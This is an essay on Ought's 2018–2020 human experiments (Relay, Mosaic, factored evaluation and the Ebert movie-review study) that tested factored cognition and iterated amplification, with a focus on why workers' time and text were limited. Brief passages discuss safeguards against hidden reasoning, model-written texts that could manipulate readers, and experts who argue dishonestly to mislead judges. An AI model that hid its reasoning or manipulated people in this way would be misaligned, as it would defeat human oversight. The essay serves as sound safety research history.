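# Time and context limits on human workers as stand-ins for bounded model components

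## What do the human workers stand for, and why are they limited?

Several proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe would build a strong system out of many small calls to a weaker one. Someone splits a hard question into easier ones, and separate workers answer those and pass their answers back up until the original question can be answered. The proposals rest on the empirical assumption that difficult thinking can be divided into short pieces, and that a worker can do one piece without understanding the whole. When the idea took shape, around 2018, language models were too weak to test it, so researchers used people instead. Each person got a few minutes and a fragment of the task, and stood in for a *model component*, a single bounded call to an AI model inside a larger system. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the central experiments between 2018 and 2020. They included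 Relay, in which programmers passed a problem to someone new every ten minutes, and Mosaic, in which people worked on separate branches of a tree of questions.

What we can learn about AI from such an experiment depends on why the person had only ten minutes. The possible reasons do not all justify the same limit.

### One question, three workers

A multiplication from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* makes the idea concrete. One worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" She does not work it out. She asks two subquestions, 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. A second worker sees only the first product and returns 1,505,700. A third sees only the other and returns 250,950. Neither of them knows that anybody asked about 351. The first worker now has both numbers on her page, adds them to one more 5019, and replies 1,761,669. (In Ought's version she delegates even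 that last sum, to a fourth worker.)

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks that different workers solve separately. Each piece of work is a *node*. A worker's *visible context* is everything she can read while working on a node, and her *time budget* is the number of minutes she may spend on that node.

Arithmetic is easy to split into subquestions because its rules determine the split. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketched a harder case, which is deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Subquestions might compare the designs' usefulness and costs and look for risks in each, and all of these split further, down to details such as average waiting times. At every level, somebody also has to decide how to weigh a cheaper network against a more reliable one. That decision has no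 correct answer to look up, which is why the proposal keeps a human in the system. The human's values enter through the subquestions she chooses and the way she combines the answers.

### Amplification and distillation

Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to introduce *amplification*, which makes a question-answerer stronger by letting it consult copies of itself on subquestions. In the experiment, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer appears at once. With their help, you could answer many questions that you couldn't answer alone. This is one step of amplification. In a second step, each copy gets 100 assistants of its own.

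The labour required from real people grows quickly. Two full steps need 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours for a single question, and a third step needs over a million workers. *Distillation* avoids this by training one fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow amplified group, so the next round can start from the model and never has to run the whole tree.

Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, walks through the cycle with a person called Hannah:

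1. Engineers train a model, A1, to imitate Hannah's answers. It comes out slightly less competent than she is, but it answers in milliseconds what would take her hours.
2. Hannah gets access to A1 and can send it subquestions. Hannah with A1 should do better than Hannah alone.
3. Engineers train A2 to imitate Hannah-with-A1. Hannah then gets A2, and the cycle repeats.

Each distillation loses a little capability, and each amplification has to gain back more than was lost. Hannah stays the same throughout. Harth points out that, in the imitation steps, a fast model can match a slow group only if there is a faster way to reach the same answers. An unlimited tree of Hannahs could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but no model trained in this way could.

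Christiano and his co-authors ran a small version of the cycle without a Hannah. In their notation, H is the expert and X is the model that learns. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives its own answer. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H would do and takes over most of H's work. H′ and X then produce many questions and answers together, and X trains on them.

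One of the five test tasks was to find where a given element ends up after many applications of a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 elements. H could split 2k reshuffles into two runs of k, so it asked X where the element would be after the first k, and then where it would be after k more. X's answers were random at first and therefore useless, but H could look up a single reshuffle directly, so it solved the smallest cases without help. Once X had learned those, H could use X's answers to solve the next larger cases, which X then learned in turn. Christiano and colleagues found that on all five tasks, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers.

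In these runs, H was code written for each task. The paper states plainly that such runs do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems, so the human experiments had to test this.

### The ideal tree, and its two parameters

Paul Christiano had already named the limiting case HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. As one commenter noted, no work would ever get done if every Hugh merely passed his question on. The process produces answers only if each Hugh answers what he can and passes down something easier than what he received.

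The definition doesn't specify how long Hugh may think. In a comment beneath paulfchristiano's post, Harth observed that HCH is therefore a family of schemes with two parameters, written as subscripts: the human *h* and the time *t* each human has. A tree of physicists with a day each and a tree of passers-by with ten minutes each are both HCH. Nobody can build either one exactly, partly because the scheme needs unlimited copies of *h* and partly because it needs to freeze each copy in time while the copies below it work. Harth left open whether any human exists for whom HCH with *t* = 1 hour would give superintelligent answers. That depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, roughly the claim that hard questions can be broken down repeatedly into easier ones whose answers settle them.

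An exchange on the same page shows how little anyone knew about the effect of *t*. A commenter proposed one day per human, ten queries each and ten levels, which comes to about 1.1 billion people working for a day, or three million years of labour. paulfchristiano guessed that the hardest thing they could do was roughly to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could pass around references to long texts, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. This is a good objection because it concerns *t* alone, and adding another billion people would not obviously help any one worker understand derivatives within a day.

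### The workspace and the stateless worker

In a May 2018 talk for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller described a version of this tree that real people could staff. Each person works in a *workspace*, a page with a question at the top, a scratchpad for notes, and a list of subquestions with their answers. The worker can reply to the question, edit the scratchpad, or ask a subquestion, which a different person handles in a separate workspace. Every workspace comes with an allowance of further work that the worker divides among the subquestions, which keeps the tree finite.

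Stuhlmüller then described the worker as a stateless map from contexts to actions. A *context* is a frozen snapshot of a workspace, and an *action* is the next thing the person does. "Stateless" means that the same context leads to the same action, whatever the person was doing an hour earlier. A transition function then takes the context and the action and creates the new workspaces. If the worker asks a subquestion, for instance, the function produces an updated version of her own workspace and a new one for whoever will answer.

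The abstraction has two uses. If the system has already shown someone an identical page, it can reuse that person's action instead of asking a human again. If the page is new, a model trained on recorded pairs of page and action can try to predict what a human would do. Both uses fail if the action depended on something that was never on the page. For example, a worker who remembers a useful formula from the previous node will write it down, and the record won't show where it came from.

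People are not stateless or interchangeable. Stuhlmüller said he would pretend that all the humans were essentially identical, though he called this "obviously false."

HCH also requires time to freeze while a worker waits for an answer, which is hard to arrange with real people. If a worker with 15 minutes asks a subquestion and her clock keeps running, the whole tree below her has to finish within her 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of asking. Ought's taxonomy considers three alternatives. The organisers can pause her clock, but then she can keep thinking without using up her time, which the taxonomy counts as breaking one of the project's key constraints. They can pause the clock and give the page to a new person when the answer arrives. Or they can have her write down in advance a simple rule for combining the answers. The taxonomy prefers a new person, but acknowledges that this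 loses whatever the first worker had in her head, and suggests notes on the page as a remedy. A single "worker" in such a tree may therefore be several people in succession who share only what is on the page.

### Why use people at all?

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), gave the fullest argument for running these experiments with humans only. They focused on debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Whether debate works depends heavily on the psychology of the judge, and the interesting difficulties may only show up in natural-language arguments about real questions. Machine learning in 2019 could not produce such arguments, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, learning what they could about judges and rules, and applying the lessons once AI systems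 could debate this way. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, though here nothing would be hidden. Irving and Askell cited Ought's project, in which teams of people mimicked iterated amplification, as similar work.

They also gave an example of how a time limit can make the substitution misleading. In one of their trial games, two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. One tells the truth about it and the other lies. The judge can undermine the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest debater does this easily, while the liar struggles because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. The honest debater wins, but this may be because people lie poorly under time pressure, which need not be true of an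 AI debater.

The argument also fits amplification, except that the design permanently keeps a real human, Hannah or H, above the copies of the model. In an all-human tree, the rest of the workers stand in for the copies, while the person at the top plays herself. The model they stand in for does not exist yet, and engineers will have trained it to answer as a person would with 15 minutes and possibly some helpers. On this reading, the engineers have to make the future model resemble the worker. Much of the confusion about time limits comes from assuming that the worker has to resemble an existing model.

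### Three reasons for a short limit

One reason to limit the workers is that models learn from examples, and short examples of human work are cheaper than long ones. Ought gives this reason in outline. Training a system to deliberate requires data on deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get it was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts, with many small tasks instead of one long one. The 2018 experiments give a related result. A model needed tens of millions of examples to learn the five tasks from correct answers, but between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, to learn only how to break them up.

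If H had been a person who spent ten minutes on each call, 24,000 calls would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Ten million examples would have taken more than 800 years. The absolute figures mean little, because Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls than their toy ones. The saving they measured also came from asking H for something simpler, without a time limit. Still, it is easy to extend the idea to time limits, since a step that takes an hour costs six times as much to record as one that takes ten minutes.

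Stuhlmüller explicitly gave preventing hidden state as a reason for the limits. If a different user sees each workspace, and only for a short time, "e.g. 15 minutes", he said, no unobserved state can build up. The concern is mainly safety. Ought's programme aimed at systems in which people have recorded, and would endorse, every step, so that a bad outcome could only come about through a chain of such steps. If someone does important thinking in their head over three weeks, nobody can inspect that chain, and no model can learn it from the written record.

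He called this a guarantee, which seems too strong. A person can think a good deal in 15 minutes without writing it down, as the taxonomy acknowledges when it discusses the internal state lost when a worker is replaced. It even suggests having each worker make a single change to a page instead of taking several actions over 15 minutes. In the talk, a single action should take "at most a few minutes". The limit comes mainly from replacing the person, and the clock only bounds how much internal state each new person can accumulate before leaving.

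**A worker as weak as the model.** This reason has the least support in writing, though it is the one readers most easily supply for themselves. The reasoning is that a model of limited ability will do each node, so the person should have limited ability too, and giving her only ten minutes is one way to limit her. The title of the 2018 paper suggests this with the words "weak experts", but the expert there is weak relative to the task, able to break it up but not to solve it directly. Christiano and colleagues set no time limit on H and did not ask for H and X to match in ability. Such a match seems hard to require, since X starts out answering at random and is meant to end up approximating an enormous team of copies of H. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from actual humans, but they did not discuss matching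 those humans' ability to the model's.

Stuhlmüller's talk comes closest to explaining the limits when he argues that a system meant to one day go beyond what people know cannot rely on most of what its human workers know about the world. For example, a worker could simply judge whether one sentence contradicts another, but this would not work for a language that none of the workers speak. The alternative is to break the understanding of a sentence into many small steps that make little use of the worker's own intuition for the language. A time limit cannot enforce this restriction on ability, because a native speaker can notice the contradiction in two seconds.

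A weaker, related reason does have good support. Ought planned to test decomposition on problems that people normally solve by sleeping on them or by first working through half a textbook, and asked whether a group could solve them with no individual spending more than 15 minutes. The limit makes each worker too weak to do the whole task, so any success has to come from the tree. How strongly the limit has this effect depends on the ratio between the time budget and the time one person would need for the task. Fifteen minutes is a severe limit on a problem that takes a week, but hardly any limit on one that takes twenty minutes.

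### What each reason would have an experimenter do

If a laboratory pays one person to do forty nodes of the same tree, at ten minutes each, it gets cheap data, probably cheaper than if it hired forty people, since she needs the instructions only once. But she remembers the first node when she works on the second, so this arrangement doesn't exclude hidden state. If the laboratory instead hires forty strangers and gives each of them an hour, only what is on the page passes between nodes. The data then cost six times as much, however, and each stranger has an hour to build up thoughts that never reach the record.

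Limiting cost, then, requires a cap on minutes but no restriction on memory. Preventing hidden state requires ruling out memory between nodes, and minutes matter only because memory grows with them. Neither plan changes how able the forty people are. A mathematician with ten minutes has less time than usual but knows the same mathematics. To make the workers as weak as a particular model, the laboratory would have to select them by skill, or forbid them to use certain knowledge, and then check them against that model on the same nodes. The number of minutes would be one setting among several, and the right value would change with every new model.

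## How were the time budgets chosen, and what happened under them?

The ten-minute turn is older than Ought's experiments. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, proposed turning Christiano's ideas into a game he called relay programming. An organiser emails a hard programming problem to one player, who has ten minutes to work on it and must then reply with the email that the next player should receive. New players take over one at a time until somebody finds the answer.

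### Ten minutes, fifteen minutes, ninety seconds

Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Problem 62 asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original. For example, the digits of 41,063,625 make three cubes, those of 345, 384 and 405. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve the problem. He doubted that he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. Five hours is thirty ten-minute turns, so a relay would need about that many turns even if nothing were lost between players.

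He didn't expect the first player to start coding. She might instead think of three approaches and list tasks at the top of the email: look into each approach, summarize how promising it is, then read the summaries and pursue the best one. The last task would include an instruction to return to the summaries if that approach failed. Other players might spend a whole turn shortening the notes.

Shlegeris wanted to know how much slower work becomes when it is divided into ten-minute pieces, and how the slowdown varies with the length of the piece. Working in ten-second pieces seemed impossible to him, and working in two-week pieces seemed much easier. He guessed that building a web application's front end would take less than twice as long as usual, because the steps come in an obvious order. He doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into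 idiomatic French without translation tools, but he thought this example was unfair because the translation would take him a long time anyway.

He gave no reason for choosing ten minutes. He picked a problem that was too long to solve within the limit, and for a first trial he suggested a much easier one, meant to take 45 minutes. The ten-minute limit was a convention, and Ought kept it in Relay, its version of the game.

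The choice of fifteen minutes has hardly more justification. In its March 2018 taxonomy, Ought defined the human worker as someone with 15 minutes. The thought experiment with 100 fast copies starts from the same figure, and there Ought gave examples of what a person could and couldn't do in that time. A person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but probably can't learn enough about an unfamiliar branch of physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. These examples hold about as well for ten minutes or thirty. Stuhlmüller's argument about hidden state supports a short limit but no particular number, and he gave his own number only as an example, introduced with "e.g."

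The closest thing to a principled bound is the taxonomy's condition that workers can leave notes for their successors as long as people can write and read those notes in the time available. This sets a minimum time budget, which depends on the task.

The 15-minute figure wasn't based on experience either, since people at Ought were writing and speaking about 15-minute workers before they had watched a group work under any limit. In July 2018, two months after Stuhlmüller's talk, Ought reported that it had run only informal tests with single users. It was planning a first experiment with about five people to learn how much harder decomposition becomes when each person actually sees only one piece.

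Turns in the Mosaic sessions that autumn were usually limited to 90 seconds. Ought reported this limit in its December 2018 update but did not explain it. Practical considerations may have forced it. In a one-hour session, eight people could complete at most 320 turns of 90 seconds, but only 32 of 15 minutes. One person could also answer a test question in 5 to 10 minutes, so a worker with 15 minutes could have answered the whole question without splitting it.

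Relative to the task, the 90-second limit was no harsher than the ten-minute one. Ninety seconds was between a seventh and a third of the time one person would need. The Relay problems took a lone player 20 to 90 minutes, so a ten-minute turn was between a ninth and a half of that time. Both limits were far milder than the one in Shlegeris's example, which was a thirtieth. They were milder still compared with what Ought hoped to attempt eventually, such as problems that people solve overnight or after reading half a textbook.

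### Relay

Ben Goldhaber built the software for Relay and ran the experiment from September to November 2018. Each player had a shared document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player saw only the problem, and later players also saw the notes and code accumulated so far. A chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically. One of the simpler problems was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers.

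Ought's name for this structure is *iteration*. For three workers, the taxonomy has the formula

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the problem, the number is how many calls to a worker remain, and the last entry is the partial answer so far. The innermost call comes first. That worker gets the problem and a blank start, and knows that two people will follow. In Relay nobody knew how many would follow, so a player couldn't tell whether to prepare for a long chain or make a dash for the answer.

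Relay limited players' time but not their context. A player could read everything that earlier players had written, if ten minutes was enough time. Ought left context unrestricted to see what strategies people would invent when the software didn't force them to split the problem.

The two accounts of the experiment differ slightly. In December 2018, Ought counted 98 people who signed up, 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work. Goldhaber and Owain Evans counted 103 volunteers and 48 hours in their fuller account, published in July 2020. In both accounts, the players started 40 problems and solved four.

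The relay's four solutions out of 40 problems are weak evidence against decomposition, because the time budget was short. The 48 hours allowed an average of about 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans expected a single player to need 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower. Even if nothing were lost between players, the longest problems would have taken more than 72 minutes. If working in relay doubled the time, the problems would have taken between 40 minutes and three hours.

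The players also spread their turns unevenly, which the average doesn't show. By the 2018 count, 25 problems had at least five attempts, so the other 15 had at most four, or no more than 40 minutes of work. A chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem, while the other problems averaged about an hour each. It seems fairer to call many of the 36 unsolved problems abandoned than failed.

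Some of the failed attempts were close. Seven people made significant progress on a problem called Empty Chairs without finishing it. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by one hundred-millionth, which counts as unsolved.

Even with more time per problem, the result would be hard to interpret, because nobody gave the same 40 problems to people working alone. Ought noted that skill at Project Euler varies widely and that some of the volunteers couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions. A chain could therefore fail because decomposition failed or because too few of its members knew the mathematics. Goldhaber and Evans first called the relay less efficient than a single person, but further on in the same account they softened this to "probably" and limited it to inexperienced players, since they had made no rigorous comparison. Goldhaber later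 added that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

Inexperience was probably a large part of it. A good turn in Relay improves the next player's position, but people used to solving problems themselves tend to push for as much progress as they can. Ought found that players needed several attempts to get a feel for this. The 98 people made 281 attempts, fewer than three each on average, and a small group did much of the work, so many volunteers must have left before they had learned the game.

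### Forty-one players and one wrong line

Lack of time does not explain the longest chain so easily. Its problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, concerns numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears at least once. The players' program kept a bitmask, a row of yes-or-no marks that recorded which digits had appeared. One line wrongly marked the number's first digit as absent, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought that the error probably contributed to the failure, and that players had struggled to find it in ten minutes because the problem was so large and complex.

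In the smallest case, ten digits, only 9876543210 qualifies. Its only 9 is at the front, so a program with this mistake would miss the 9, reject the number, and count zero solutions instead of one.

Checking that single case takes a minute or two and would have shown a player that something was wrong. Finding the faulty line afterwards is harder, since it requires some understanding of both the problem and the code. So the episode is better evidence about debugging than about ten-minute work in general. Players also had reason to suspect bugs, because some players did introduce them and, as Ought observed, it is difficult to be confident that no one has done so earlier when the other participants are strangers. After Relay, Ought recommended several strategies, including creating tests for the correctness of subproblems.

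Its other recommendations were to spend part of the turn simplifying what the next player will see, restating the problem if necessary, and to keep a task list that separates tasks that are ready to do from those that someone still has to make concrete. Players had already begun marking their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs so that newcomers could tell what to skip.

One player later said that on some problems he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and reading it took his entire turn. He made the most progress when a predecessor had left a definite job. For a problem about prime numbers, someone had worked out that the program needed a fast test of whether a number is prime. This was a *self-contained subtask*, one that a worker can solve without knowing the larger task it came from, and he could write it in ten minutes. The players solved another problem, Prize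 Strings, in three attempts by building quickly on one another's work.

Because of the difficulties with strangers and beginners, Ought started running Relay with small teams, then set the project aside. Every player had been given ten minutes, so the results could not show how the slowdown changes with the length of the turn, as Shlegeris had asked.

### Mosaic

Mosaic limited context by showing each participant one workspace at a time, following Stuhlmüller's design. Ought originally planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this was harder than expected, so software did it instead. The software made sure that two people never worked in the same workspace at once, and that subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

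Over about two months in late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI safety) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some discussion. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Every session except the last had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

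Mosaic counted each workspace's allowance in time, and a worker's own turn used up part of it. Suppose a question arrives with 20 minutes. The first worker uses 90 seconds, asks two subquestions and gives each eight minutes. That leaves two and a half minutes for whoever combines the answers. If one branch needs only five of its eight minutes, it would be sensible to return the other three, which is also the rule in Ought's taxonomy. In practice, participants were unsure whether to use all of a branch's time or return what they couldn't use well, and Ought concluded that shared norms on such points matter a great deal.

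Ought at first asked people to restrain themselves, for example by not using all their time, but soon let them do anything the software allowed. After that, only limits built into the software constrained them, which may be why so much of the work went into the budgets.

The short time limit did less to prevent hidden state than one might expect, because participants could return to the same question several times. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions, each with its own tree. Someone who spent only half the hour on 90-second turns would complete 20 turns, or about four per tree if the software spread the work evenly. By the fourth turn on a tree, she would know things about the passage that weren't written on her page. Ought also wanted a mostly stable group so that people could become good at decomposing questions, which made such memories more likely.

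The main finding was that SAT questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with decomposition. That is a slowdown of about 12 times if the questions that were quickest for one person were also quickest with decomposition, and anything from 6 to 24 times otherwise. Ought did not specify whether the hours were elapsed time or the combined working time of everyone involved. If they were elapsed time and several people worked at once, the total labour was even greater.

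Because the sessions lasted only an hour, the group finished few of the questions it attempted. As with Relay, running out of time doesn't show that the participants couldn't have solved a question. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of the questions with more total time, and was confident they could learn to solve such questions reliably. It also suspected that the sessions had not reached the hard part of the problem. Ought said that, if pressed, it would call decomposition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

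To save time, Ought introduced *oracles*, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information who directly answered the subquestions that would reveal the least about whether decomposition works. For instance, if everyone agrees that a group could answer a subquestion by splitting it up, watching the group do so for half an hour reveals little. An oracle can answer it quickly, leaving the other participants more time for subquestions where decomposition might fail.

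This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a tree with oracles shows only that limited workers can do their part if somebody supplies the rest correctly, not that they can solve the whole question. The conclusion then depends on the experimenters' judgement of which branches are easy, and a branch that looks easy can contain the crucial step. Ought came to a similar view in 2019, when it considered letting an adversary choose which branches to expand. The adversary would win by finding a place where decomposition fails.

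### Why Ought gave up the clock

After the seven sessions, Ought still thought that time budgets worked in one sense, because they forced people to divide the task. But it objected to the "frantic action" they caused, which might make the problem harder than necessary. A worker had 90 seconds to read the page, decide whether to answer or split the question, and word any subquestions so that a stranger could understand them. The next worker relies on careful wording, which takes time. The time limit could therefore spoil the decomposition that the session was supposed to test, and a bad answer might reflect the rush more than the worker's limited view.

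Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead of time, for example by allowing only 400 characters in or out of a workspace. Like a time limit, a character limit forces people to divide a long task, but it lets them think before they write.

The evidence for this change was thin. Only one session had run without time limits, and Ought did not report running the same questions both ways. Stuhlmüller later explained that the early experiments changed a lot from week to week and were meant to produce feedback on the set-up rather than data about decomposition. Ought did vary people's thinking time in a separate project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which aimed to train models to predict slow judgements from fast ones. As Ought described it, participants judged how likely political statements and numerical estimates were to be true, then judged them again with more time.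 But each person worked on the whole statement alone, so the project did not measure how shorter turns affect a divided task.

Removing the time limit could also bring back some of the hidden thinking and expense that short turns were meant to curb, although a 400-character page at least gives a worker less to think about.

By the following year, Ought was describing its limits in characters and questions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that in March 2019 it stopped asking people to produce answers by decomposition and had them evaluate answers instead. In these *factored evaluation* experiments, two experts who had read a whole text, such as a music review, gave competing answers to a question about it, one honest and one meant to mislead. A judge had to pick the honest answer after reading at most 650 characters and asking no more than six questions. The experts also gave competing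 answers to each of her questions, and another judge had to choose between those in the same way.

The published rules set no time limit for the judge. Contractors earned $25 an hour and could take their turns at any time of day, which is hard to combine with a 90-second limit. However, Ought described the experts as people who know more than the judge and have longer to think.

One reason for the change was the size of the trees. Ought had found that answering any interestingly complex question by decomposition required extremely large trees, and evaluation turned out to have the same problem. In an extreme case, one tree still had no answer at the top after more than two months, though 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Under the old rules, at 90 seconds each, those assignments would have taken less than five hours of work. Because there was no shared session, much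 of the two months was presumably spent waiting for the next person to take a turn.

Ought responded by exploring less of the tree. In a variant called Most Interesting Branch, the two experts agreed on one path to explore and deferred to each other's answers everywhere else. Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

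## How was the text each worker could see limited, and with what effect?

A *bandwidth limit* caps the number of characters that may pass into or out of a node. Ought wanted to allow 400 characters in or out of a workspace, which is about 70 words of English. Such a limit restricts what the worker knows about the task but not how long she considers it, so she can spend an hour on her 70 words and still know nothing about the rest of the passage.

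A time budget controls only loosely what a worker knows. In 90 seconds a fast reader may finish an exam passage while a slow one reaches the middle, and the experimenter can't tell afterwards what either absorbed. With a bandwidth limit, both see the same page, and the software keeps a copy of it. But the copy doesn't show what a worker already knew. If the passage comes from a novel she knows, 400 characters may be enough to remind her of the plot.

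### Pointers

A strict limit rules out many questions. A worker can't ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car if the novel has to fit into the question, or delegate an essay if the essay has to fit into the reply. Stuhlmüller, who gave both examples in his 2018 talk, proposed *pointers*, short references to longer texts, as the remedy. A worker can put a pointer into a question to pass on a text without reading it, and the recipient can open the pointer.

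Suppose workers have to add up a list of a thousand numbers. The first worker sees the question, the first number, say 17, and a pointer to the other 999. She asks for the sum of the numbers behind the pointer and adds 17 to the answer. The next worker does the same with the second number, and so on, so each worker reads only one number from the list. Stuhlmüller noted that any algorithm can run this way. If such a system can't solve a problem, it is because workers with short tasks couldn't put the right procedure together.

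However, the number of workers rises quickly. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 600,000 characters, so 1,500 workers would each have to read 400 characters before anyone could start combining their findings.

Workers can also get round the limit by opening one pointer after another, reading the whole novel in small pieces and remembering it. In its early internal trials, Ought asked people not to open too many pointers. Unless the software counts opened text towards the cap, the limit depends on workers choosing to follow it.

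Stuhlmüller thought that very short, or "low-bandwidth", messages would make the worker easier to automate and reduce one security risk. A long text has room for something that manipulates its reader, and in a large tree many of the texts would come from models that nobody has checked. But with short messages, someone has to split every task into pieces of a sentence or two, even tasks that people do by absorbing a lot of material at once. Stuhlmüller guessed that the right amount of text was at least slightly more than in his own examples, and wanted experiments with people to inform the choice.

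### Judges who have not read the text

By 2019 the limit had another purpose, which Stuhlmüller explained that year in Ought's talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. People will want answers from experts, human or machine, who know more than they do and may not act in their interests. To study this, an experimenter needs a judge who knows less than the experts, and can arrange that by withholding the text from the judge. In the talk's example, the experts read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge has never heard of the project and must decide whether it could have worked. She can ask for the best argument on one side, and a second judge then assesses its strength.

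Not having read the article stands in for lacking a specialist's knowledge. But the judge could read the article in a few minutes, and nobody could catch up with a real specialist that fast. Ought planned to move on to real specialists later.

Judges who can't read the text need something they can trust. In Ought's 2019 music-review experiments they could trust the quotes, because experts could not falsify a quote or its position in the text. Even so, by October Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited only music reviews and the particular rules. Skilled participants also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began looking into giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

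The next experiment was simpler. Ought's own staff wrote the arguments, the trees had at most two levels, and several judges assessed every step.

### Fifty-one movie reviews

William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and four colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. In each trial, an expert read a whole Roger Ebert movie review, up to about 5,000 characters long, and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim had to be clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert gave it a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%. The same expert argued for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to undermine that argument.

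Ought prepared every case at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with 200 characters each of supporting and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the expert placed subclaims between the claim and the quotes. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Each judge was supposed to see only one step, without the rest of the argument or the review. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually sees the whole exchange before declaring a winner.

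At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their estimates with a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, which is below a threshold of 23%, so the step fails. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

Ought restricted its analysis to 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, because two others had too few judgments. It collected 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where a tree had just over four steps on average. Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. In the results below, *recall* is the share of true claims accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of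 all verdicts that were right.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Only the depth-2 column adds up to 49 trees. The other two columns each add up to 51, so they apparently include the two trees that Ought said it had left out. This matters little, because accuracy at depth 1 would be between 63% and 67% without them.

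It matters more that Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. In the depth-0 column, the judges saw only the claim. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when forced to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 right. Yet the fitting still produced a setting with perfect precision, which accepted just two claims. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 51%.

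At depth 2, the best setting was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, so one sceptical judge at one step could, in effect, cause the whole argument to be rejected. Accuracy fell to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Accuracy depended this much on the setting because the judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, and the average was usually above 50% even when the expert thought the claim false.

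When Ought took the 25th percentile at every step, nine trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim. This suggests that judges who see only one step can still sometimes find the bad step.

If decomposition works, deeper trees should also do better, but Ought did not find a significant difference between depths 1 and 2. The depth-2 trees had about 32 judgments each and the depth-1 trees about seven, so even the small gain in the table may come from having more people look. The sample also favoured depth 2, because Ought's staff knew the aims of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best.

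### The high-school activists

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes may well picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Someone who reads the whole review can tell, partly because one of the activists is a college graduate, but the clues are hard to condense into a short quote.

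Ought described the problem in terms of probabilities. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

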